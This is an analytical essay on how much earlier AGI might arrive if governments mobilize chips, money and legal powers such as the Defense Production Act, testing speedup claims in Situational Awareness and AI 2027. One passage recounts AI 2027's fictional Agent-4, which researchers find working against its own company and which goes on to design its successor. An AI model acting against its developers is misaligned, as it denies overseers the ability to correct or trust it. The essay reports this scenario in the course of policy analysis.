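# How much sooner would state mobilization bring AGI? The speedups assumed in scenario forecasts

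## What state mobilization is and how a speedup is measured

In artificial intelligence (AI), state mobilization means a government directing money, chips, electrical power, people or legal force toward building advanced AI faster or under its own control. So far private companies have done most of the building, with little government oversight. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged the United States to race to artificial general intelligence with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Several well-known forecasts assume that something similar will happen. Forecasts that include such a program usually also include an explicit or implicit claim that it saves time.

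### Milestones, compute and two kinds of forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. A common one, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses, is AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. This threshold is so broad that it is hard to date, so forecasters place narrower milestones around it. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, includes a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, and much faster and more cheaply. The furthest milestone is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A government could bring one milestone forward without moving another, so a claimed speedup means little until its author names the milestone.

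Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which companies use to train and run models and to test research ideas. Forecasters measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Progress also comes from better algorithms, meaning training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current progress to algorithms.

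They measure AI's own contribution to algorithmic research with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster that research goes with AI help than without it, given the same compute. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half, including the time experiments take to run. The multiplier describes only relative speed. If ordinary research would run into diminishing returns after some years, faster research would run into the same ones sooner.

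A scenario is one concrete story about the future. AI 2027 has two endings that branch from a shared beginning. Its authors wrote it period by period, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they call it one of many possible futures. A quantitative timeline model instead gives a probability distribution over dates, and people can easily confuse the two. When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. One would expect this gap, because AGI could arrive decades after the mode but not long before it.

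The story in AI 2027 is based on quantitative forecasts in its *Research* supplements. To forecast the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, for example, AI 2027 estimates how long humans alone would need to reach each successive milestone, then uses the progress multiplier to shorten that time.

Whether a forecast is a story or a model greatly affects how its speedup can be measured. If the government in a story takes over the laboratories and AGI follows six months later, the story doesn't show when AGI would have come without the takeover, so the author has to supply that date separately. A model can be run twice, once with the state's extra chips and once without, provided it has an input that the state's action would change.

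### From permits to nationalization

At the light end of mobilization, a government can issue permits for data centers and power plants faster. Subsidies are a step up from this. The main American instrument for defense industries is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Its Title III also covers loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and outright subsidies to expand production, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A government can also buy from companies through defense contracts and write conditions into them.

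Equity stakes make the state a part-owner. In July 2025, the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which could make the department its largest shareholder. The department relied on Title III of the DPA, which does not explicitly authorize buying shares. When the DPA lapsed in late 2025, the minerals explorer Trilogy Metals disclosed that a planned 10% federal stake would have to wait until Congress renewed the law, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

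Under soft nationalization, the state goes further and gains effective control of AI companies through contracts, legal pressure or a joint project. Under full nationalization, it also owns them. Hastings-Woodhouse places a single AGI project under direct government control at the extreme end of the range, and adds that the government might get there without nationalizing any company, by monopolizing the compute that rival projects would need. People working inside a lab might find it hard to tell the heaviest kind of soft nationalization from full nationalization.

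These forms are listed from least to most state control, but there is no reason to expect more control to save more time. A permit that lets a power plant open a year early might save more time than a takeover that leaves the number of chips unchanged.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The original DPA allowed the government to requisition materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*, but Congress let that power lapse on June 30, 1953 (Levin 2025, testimony to a House committee). A president who wanted to own an AI company would therefore need some other legal basis.

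The Defense Production Act's remaining powers are still strong. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against that AI company, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) begins with the government's power under Title I to require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, for software as well as hardware, and the power is well established. Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. There is much less precedent for allocation. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise hardly used it in seventy years.

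Lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to supply something it does not already make. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, objects that Congress would have had to grant so large a power clearly. The Commerce Department's own regulation lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. If the government demands an existing model without the company's usage restrictions, it can argue that it wants the same product on different terms, while the company can answer that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

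An order to retrain a model would have a weaker legal basis, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's training decisions as editorial choices. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical of claims to vast executive power based on ambiguous wording.

Other limits are more directly relevant to a crash program. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without serious dislocation. The text in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) excludes employment contracts from the priority power, so the president cannot use that power to order a researcher from one laboratory to another. Title III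 purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall require an act of Congress, though presidents waive this requirement fairly regularly.

Congress must also renew the law periodically. It most recently moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap measure (Congressional Record, 2026). A pending House bill would extend the law to 2031 but limit the Title I priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service.

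Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a literal reading of the act seems to permit a government monopoly on frontier compute, but that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The dispute itself takes time, which matters in a forecast measured in months. Rozenshtein expects that a company under a DPA order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. But the government may never have to issue one, because companies that believe the threat may give way in negotiation. Soft nationalization could well happen this way.

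### Four meanings of "faster"

People who expect a state to speed up AI may have any of four quantities in mind.

An input speedup is how much earlier a given quantity of compute or money becomes available. If a government opens a data center with 500,000 H100e in January, and the same capacity would otherwise have opened in July, the input speedup is six months. This is the easiest of the four speedups to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that AGI will arrive sooner, because chips that arrive early may sit idle for lack of electricity or ideas worth testing.

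A faster pace of research means more progress per month. How much calendar time it saves depends on how late it begins. Suppose that R months of work remain at the ordinary pace and that the state multiplies the pace by m. The work then takes R/m months, and the saving is

R − R/m.

If twelve months of work remain at the ordinary pace and mobilization makes the work go 1.5 times as fast, it takes eight months, saving four. With three months left, the same boost saves one month. The saving can never exceed the time remaining, R, however large the speed multiplier, m, becomes, so a government that steps in near the end can save little time, whatever its resources.

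The four-month saving assumes that everything speeds up. If the state speeds up algorithmic research alone, and algorithms contribute half of all progress, the 1.5-fold boost raises the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.25 and saves 2.4 months. Serial bottlenecks, which are research steps that must follow one another, also reduce the saving because extra resources cannot shorten them in proportion. If such steps take up six of the twelve months and do not shrink at all, the boost applies only to the other six and saves two months. Moving the staff to a secure site could easily cancel that saving.

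A milestone speedup is how much earlier a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the state's action. A forecaster who writes that mobilization brings AGI sooner needs to support a claim of this kind, and evidence that chips would arrive early or that a laboratory would be busier does not establish it without further argument.

A lead over a rival is also a separate measure, because it is the gap between two arrival dates. AI 2027 measures leads in months, and early in the story competitors are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, its fictional American front-runner. A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because the follower slows down. In the story, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's model. Preventing the theft would protect OpenBrain's lead without speeding up its research.

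In a hypothetical example, country A is on course to build a superhuman coder in 24 months. Country B is on course to build one in 30, partly because it copies what leaks from A's laboratories. A's government then considers sealing the laboratories.

| Case | A arrives | B arrives | A's lead | Milestone speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state action | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | None |
| A seals its laboratories at no cost to its own work | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | None |
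| Sealing them also slows A's researchers | Month 26 | Month 36 | 10 months | Minus 2 months |

In the middle case, A doubles its lead, but the superhuman coder arrives on the same day as before. In the last case, A's lead still grows by four months even though the milestone arrives two months late. A's government might reasonably regard either result as a success, although neither brings the technology sooner.

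### Argued and asserted speedups

An argument for a speedup needs a size, a mechanism and a comparison with what would happen otherwise. If any of these is missing, as in "A national project would greatly accelerate AGI", the speedup is only asserted, and readers can check nothing except the author's record. A forecast that includes all three is "A national project would bring AGI four months forward, because it would open a large cluster a year before any company could afford one, and the extra experiments would save four months of research." This argument may be wrong, since the cluster might open late or the experiments might save only one month, but readers can see which claims to dispute.

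The comparison is the easiest of the three requirements to leave out, and omitting it does the most damage. The baseline should be what private firms would have done anyway, rather than a world in which nobody builds anything. If a state pays for a cluster that a company was about to build, it changes only who pays. If it uses the DPA to get the chips ahead of other buyers, it also takes them from those buyers, and the national total stays the same until someone builds more capacity. Having the chips in one place might still bring a gain, but the forecaster would have to argue for that separately.

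Comparing the pace of research before and after the state steps in is not a reliable measure either, because research may already be speeding up. In AI 2027, the front-runner's progress multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 by January 2027 because the company uses each AI to help build the next. If a government had taken over the company in mid-2026, algorithmic research would have been twice as fast at the end of the year as at the beginning, even if the takeover contributed nothing.

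## The government AGI project in Situational Awareness

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it reached a wider public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on setting up and securing such a program, dates this shift to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*. This 165-page series of essays forecasts AGI around 2027 and a US government project to take charge of it at about the same time. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on methods for controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the company fired him in April 2024, which he says was because he had sought outside feedback on a safety document, and he then founded an investment fund for AGI.

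Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a prediction. He writes that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology, but he thinks the state will step in whether people like it or not. He seldom, if ever, claims that the project would bring AGI sooner, and he never says by how many months. Readers could easily assume a speedup, though, because he describes the project in the language of wartime mobilization.

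### The calendar

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which he calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expects that by then AI will be earning large technology companies more than $100 billion a year, and that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of autonomous hacking, may have alarmed Washington. In his scenario, the government project starts in "late 26/27/28". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement, follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

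The project could start before or after AGI arrives. If it starts in late 2026, it has about a year to bring AGI forward. If it starts in 2028, AGI already exists and the project can only hasten superintelligence. Aschenbrenner says that whoever runs the project will have to build AGI "fast", so he presumably has in mind either an early start or AGI arriving after 2027.

### Trends that need no government

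The 2027 date comes from the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling annually, and better algorithms had contributed about the same gain. Together they raise what he calls effective compute about tenfold a year.

Between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which he cannot put on the same scale. This means giving a model tools, memory and time to think, so that it works like a colleague rather than a chatbot.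 A second jump as large as the first could then take AI to the level of the best human experts.

Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI does not depend on government action. He assumes that by the end of that year companies will have a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, possibly over $100 billion, and that AI revenue will justify the expense.

Aschenbrenner admits that the error bars are large. Companies are running out of internet text to train on, and unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the claim of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI takes longer than Aschenbrenner thinks, a government project would have more time to help, which could strengthen the case for a speedup.

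Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion does not depend on the state either. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and he thinks they would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. In a more cautious version, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by more than 3 times a year later, and by more than 10 times in 2028 or 2029, leading to superintelligence. These dates roughly match those he gives for the government project. They give no sign that he expects the project to bring a speedup, but they don't rule it out, since he was probably describing the same future both times.

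### Why the state would take charge

*Situational Awareness* argues for the project in *IV. The Project*, mostly on grounds of power and security. The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence would decide military power, which Aschenbrenner defends in *The Free World Must Prevail*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because billions of AI scientists could compress decades of military research into a few years. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

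Every intelligence service would want to steal such a weapon, and Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that startups cannot stop them. A finished model is only a large file, and a spy could pass on a key algorithmic idea in a short conversation. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a complete private crash program on security, China could probably steal the model if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the risk to single digits would more or less require a government project. Only the state can threaten leakers with prison, subject staff to intense vetting and guard data centers like military bases.

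Aschenbrenner also thinks it would be intolerable for a private chief executive to command such a weapon. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently. He adds that the special governance structures AI companies set up for themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Competing companies would also find it hard to slow down together if a safety problem appeared.

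Aschenbrenner concludes from this that the state will take charge, but probably without seizing any company. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud providers and the AI laboratories. The laboratories would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner had written that it might be literal nationalization but need not be, and he calls his version unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. His version fits the definition of soft nationalization quite well.

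Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020 as evidence that governments can move suddenly. Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the coronavirus reaching the United States. This shows that Congress can spend quickly in an emergency, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a state can build data centers or run a research laboratory. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and he thinks the project's competence may be the most important open question.

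One could accept nearly all of this argument and still expect the project to delay AGI, because a state might reasonably take control of a dangerous weapon even if its scientists then needed longer to finish it.

### Money, power and the trillion-dollar cluster

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government project builds a trillion-dollar cluster at "record-speed" and brings together the best Western scientists and every GPU (AI chip) it can find. Allies also contribute, including Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea, which matter for the chip supply.

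In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner extends the trend in training compute to estimate the size of the largest cluster. He gets about 10 million H100e in 2028, costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and about 100 million H100e in 2030, costing over $1 trillion and drawing 100 gigawatts, or more than 20% of US electricity production. The existing trend therefore already leads to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, although he remarks that it may take a national consortium. A project that started in 2028 and finished the cluster in 2030 could well build it in record time, but no earlier than the trend predicts.

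AGI also probably does not need this cluster. Aschenbrenner thinks it "pretty likely" that about $100 billion of hardware, or less, would be enough. He has the larger cluster in mind for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder than he expects.

He also doesn't think a shortage of money is holding companies back. He extrapolates the trend to worldwide AI investment of about $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, and says companies building training clusters have more trouble finding power, land and permits than funds. He doesn't explain how much of the trillions from Congress would add to this private spending and how much would replace it.

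Public money would matter more if private investment faltered. Aschenbrenner notes that national security could motivate a government project even if nothing else did. He also thinks a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most anyone could afford, so progress will become much slower if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s. If investors gave up before then, a state that kept paying might bring AGI forward by years. This seems to be the strongest argument for a large speedup that the series supports, but Aschenbrenner doesn't develop it or estimate the speedup.

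Aschenbrenner is more specific about permits. Natural gas could supply even the 100-gigawatt cluster, since 40 drilling rigs could sink the necessary wells in less than a year and efficient gas plants take about two years to build. But environmental review, utility regulation and transmission-line rules stretch projects of a few years to a decade or more. The government could remove these obstacles with exemptions and federal authority over land. He thus gives both the size of an input speedup and its mechanism. However, he expects that without such reforms companies would build their clusters abroad, especially in the Middle East, so the reforms might affect where clusters are built more than when they open. The reforms also don't require a national project, since a government could exempt power plants from review without intervening in the laboratories.

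### Bundling every GPU

Pooling chips is the part of the plan that requires a merger or a state. Aschenbrenner estimates that the world would make AI chips equivalent to 5 to 10 million H100s in 2024, almost enough for the cluster he expects in 2028 if they all went to one place. He uses this estimate to discuss factory capacity and doesn't connect it with the project, and in practice nobody could divert every chip.

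His growth rates allow a rough estimate, which he does not make himself, of how much time merging the leading companies would save. He expects there to be two or three of them by the time AGI is close. If three equally large companies merged and used all their chips for a single training run, the largest run would have three times as much compute, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. With effective compute growing by one order of magnitude a year, this would be a one-time saving of about six months. If the merger came in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when algorithms alone were advancing by five orders of magnitude a year, the same gain would save only about one month. The estimate leaves out any time lost in merging the companies and any benefit from running more experiments.

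How much those extra experiments would help is disputed, and Aschenbrenner's position is in tension with his call to bundle every GPU. He credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the best objection to a fast intelligence explosion. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of compute. If so, millions of automated researchers would also spend most of their time waiting for chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' methods. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet did not seem to find better algorithms much faster.

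Pooling a state's chips would relieve the main bottleneck in research if Bradbury is right, but would speed up research less if Aschenbrenner is right. The intelligence explosion would be more likely in the second case. The rumor about DeepMind is weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner still regards compute as the most important bottleneck. But he can't rely heavily on this reply and also assume that a single large pool of chips would greatly speed up research.

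### Security as a brake

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that security slows research. In *Lock Down the Labs* he argues that the country should accept security measures even if they cause, for example, a 10% slowdown, because keeping 90% of the speed is better than having China steal everything. The 10% is an illustration rather than an estimate. If it applied only to algorithms, which he says account for about half of progress, 24 months of remaining work would take about 25.

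The project he forecasts could easily do worse than this. He warns that imposing extreme security "from a standing start" would slow research much more than tightening it gradually, and he thinks that protection against the most capable states takes years to prepare. Yet he predicts that the government will act late and all at once. Researchers would move into rooms designed for classified work, submit to constant monitoring and work on clusters with no outside connection. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI laboratories in general, describes researchers under such conditions waiting for approval before they run an experiment or use a tool, with each cycle of trial and feedback becoming much longer. On Aschenbrenner's account, the project would probably begin by slowing the laboratories down. He leaves open whether pooled chips would later make up for this.

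Aschenbrenner wants the government to start early, but mainly for reasons other than reaching AGI sooner. A couple of extra years would let officials learn the subject, get a merged laboratory working and finish the security program before anyone steals the secrets.

### A lead to spend on delay

The project is also meant to allow slower development. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead of China that they can "cash in" part of the lead on safety. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months. Elsewhere he suggests a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or using a large share of the compute for safety research. The clearest figures in months that he gives for the pace of development are both for delays.

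He therefore wants the project mostly to secure a lead. He contrasts a two-year lead, which leaves time to solve safety problems, with a two-month lead, which leaves none. Much of the longer lead would come from preventing theft, which holds China back without changing when the United States reaches AGI. In the *IIIc. Superalignment* section of Situational Awareness, he complains that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, such as taking extra time before a training run. Later work on a government-led project gives it a similar purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, wants such a project to continuously assess whether it is on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

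Aschenbrenner opposes a general pause on AI and calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong, because either side could secretly restart its program and a few months' advantage might be decisive. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July 2026 essay that starts from the same danger but recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of one year.

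The assumption of a close race has also drawn criticism. In the discussion of *How did Leo do*, which scored Aschenbrenner's predictions two years later, one reader thought he had done well overall, except possibly on the race with China, a central part of his thesis. If China is further behind than he feared, the United States already has more lead time to use, and speed becomes a weaker reason for a crash program.

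### Which claims he argues for

Aschenbrenner supports his forecasts of AGI and superintelligence with numbers, mechanisms and replies to objections, but the forecasts don't include any contribution from the state. For most of his claims about the state, he omits the size of the effect, the mechanism or a comparison.

| Claim about the state | What Aschenbrenner provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
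| Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power | A rough sum, but no account of how much private spending it would replace | Asserted |
| The project will build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time | No completion date to set against the trend, which gives about 2030 | Asserted |
| Bundling every GPU will help win the race | A mechanism, but no size and no comparison | Asserted |
| Faster permits will bring power online sooner | A size in years and a mechanism, with building abroad as the main alternative | Partly argued, as an input speedup |
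| A government project will protect the American lead | A detailed mechanism and a comparison with private security, with rough sizes | Argued, as a lead and not a milestone speedup |

*Situational Awareness* never states how much earlier AGI or superintelligence would arrive because of the government project, so anyone who cites it as evidence that a Manhattan Project would bring AGI sooner has to supply their own estimate of the speedup.

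## Centralization and consolidation in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to test for a speedup than *Situational Awareness* because it assigns government actions to particular months and often gives a share of the world's AI compute. In the story, China concentrates compute by merging its AI laboratories from mid-2026 on, before any of the main milestones. The United States does something similar in only one of the two endings, in November 2027, when AI systems already do most of the research at OpenBrain, the fictional American front-runner. *AI 2027* doesn't estimate how much time either step saves, so readers can only infer a speedup by comparing dates and compute shares within the story.

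| Date | State action | OpenBrain's milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalize AI research | |
| Late 2026 | The US Defense Department starts contracting with OpenBrain | |
| February 2027 | The US adds security demands; China steals OpenBrain's best model | |
| March 2027 | | Superhuman coder |
| May 2027 | The US requires security clearances | |
| August 2027 | The US tightens chip export controls and plans a possible transfer of rivals' data centers | Superhuman AI researcher |
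| October 2027 | US officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain | |
| November 2027 (slowdown ending) | The US shuts five rivals' AGI projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain | |
| December 2027 (race ending) | | Superintelligence |
| April 2028 (slowdown ending) | | Superintelligence |

A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. AI 2027's list of milestones puts its arrival in August 2027, although the story introduces Agent-4, the model that qualifies, in September.

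### China merges its laboratories

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100 equivalents. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China's leader then orders the nationalization of AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they also exchange model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide tasks among their data centers. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

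This collective soon uses nearly half of China's compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The remaining compute sits in small clusters around the country or runs services such as social network recommendations. The zone has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but China needs at least another year to get the chips to fill it. By August 2027 the zone holds 5 million H100e, or 60% of the national stock, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere.

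This mobilization mainly increases how much compute a single project can use, by reallocating existing chips, and adds few new ones. China's stock grows at about the global rate, and its share of the world total slips from 12% to 10% by August 2027.

At the end of 2024, Chinese AGI developers used 2% to 3% of the world's AI compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, projects that they will use 12% by the end of 2027, almost entirely because China devotes 90% of its chips to AGI instead of 20% to 40%. But in the same projection, Google raises the share of its chips devoted to AGI from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from about 30% to 80%, without government orders. The leading American company goes from 5% of world compute to 20% on private money. Chinese companies facing the same incentives might therefore have moved much of their compute to AGI anyway, though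 probably not to one site or under one management.

The theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, could by itself explain why DeepCent goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027, without any help from centralization. Chinese spies steal the model, which can triple the pace of algorithmic research, in February 2027. DeepCent then has the same model as OpenBrain and needs only a month or so to run it almost as efficiently. Another source inside OpenBrain keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August. Even so, DeepCent is two months behind by August and, in the race ending, three months behind by November, so China loses ground while its centralization is most complete.

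Centralization still helps China in the scenario. Without it, DeepCent would have had fewer chips to run the stolen model on and might have fallen behind faster. The zone also has no outside network connections, which helps it withstand the American cyberattacks that follow the theft. To isolate the effect of centralization, AI 2027 would have needed one version of the story in which China centralizes but steals nothing, and another in which it steals the model but leaves its companies separate.

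### American policy up to the branching point

In AI 2027, the American government's first step is a contract in late 2026. The Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although procurement rules slow integration. AI 2027 gives the contract a high-priority DX rating, part of the system that implements the DPA's priority powers. The rating could in principle move OpenBrain up the queue for supplies, but in the scenario it doesn't bring any chips early.

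In February 2027 a White House staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President's advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the President only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team. In May the government gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to obtain a security clearance, and the company loses some staff as a result. In August the government further restricts the company's internet connections and wiretaps employees.

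None of this gives OpenBrain more compute or more researchers. The security measures mostly protect its lead and slow its own work somewhat, while the tighter export controls of August 2027 slow China. The government may help OpenBrain's pace most by not regulating it. In July the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the President supports OpenBrain.

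OpenBrain therefore reaches the superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher milestones almost entirely with private money and chips, so AI 2027's dates for them do not include a large speedup from the American state.

The August contingency plan is the first proposal that would change OpenBrain's resources. If the American lead came under threat, the government could use the DPA to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives only four months later, so even if the President had carried out the plan at once and supplied unlimited chips, it couldn't have arrived more than four months sooner. The extra compute would also have come too late to speed up the development of the superhuman coder.

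### Consolidation in only one ending

The endings diverge in October 2027, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A joint committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and superintelligence follows in December. The government never carries out its contingency plan in this ending. It has little reason to, because the American lead over DeepCent is safe, growing from two months to three. Dean's projection for the race ending is consistent with the plan going unused, since it gives the leading company about 18% of world compute in late 2027. In 2028 both governments waive regulations in special economic zones so that AI systems can build factories and robots quickly, but by then superintelligence already exists.

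In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up.

In November, in response to this loss of speed, the President uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 20 points more, but that compute is in small clusters, serves critical purposes or would take too much work to secure. A transfer of this size is at least plausible. If OpenAI is the leader, its rivals could supply the extra 30 points, since Dean projects that Google, xAI,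 Anthropic and Meta will together use about 45% of world compute for AGI development by the end of 2027.

The consolidation is a large input speedup. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so OpenBrain would have needed about nine months to multiply its chips by 2.5 on its own. But by the time of the consolidation, the superhuman coder has existed for eight months and the superhuman AI researcher for two or three, so superintelligence is the only milestone in the table that the consolidation could hasten.

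In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending, even though OpenBrain has far more compute. Consolidation is only one of two differences between the endings, so the later date doesn't show that consolidation delays AI.

| | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | OpenBrain retreats to safer models |
|---|---|---|
| **No consolidation** | Superintelligence in December 2027 | No such ending |
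| **Consolidation** | No such ending | Superintelligence in April 2028 |

The missing ending at the top right would reveal the speedup. If OpenBrain had retreated to safer models with only 20% of the world's compute, it would presumably have reached superintelligence later than April 2028, but AI 2027 doesn't say when, or whether DeepCent would have got there first. In the scenario, the consolidation is meant to protect OpenBrain's lead after it has slowed down for safety. It only partly succeeds at first. By December the two companies have AIs of similar capability, and OpenBrain then slowly pulls ahead, which AI 2027 attributes to its compute.

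AI 2027 describes the size of the consolidation and how it works, but doesn't compare it with what would have happened otherwise. It therefore at best asserts that consolidation would bring AI milestones sooner. It makes a stronger case that consolidation could help regain a lead, because the story at least shows the lead disappearing and coming back.

AI 2027 also assumes that the merger itself causes almost no delay. China needs about a year to go from sharing ideas to a single collective, while the United States closes five projects and hands over their chips within about a month. The rival companies' leaders make this possible by filing no lawsuits, accepting token payments for their compute and taking seats in OpenBrain's new management. In a note to the August plan, AI 2027 acknowledges that resistance from the chief executives would make it "a huge political and legal nightmare". It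 describes the new leadership as full of big egos and conflicts of interest, but these conflicts don't delay the research. A merger that took three or four months could easily have used up whatever time the extra chips saved.

### What the supplements model

The dates after March 2027 draw on a model in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). The model starts with the time humans alone would need for each step and shortens it using the progress multiplier, which rises smoothly between milestones.

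| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Median date in the model | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
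| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The first step, for example, would take people about four years without AI help, unless the superhuman coder already had the required skills. With a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25, it takes about four months. AI help accounts for the scenario's speed after March 2027, and the calculation does not include any government action.

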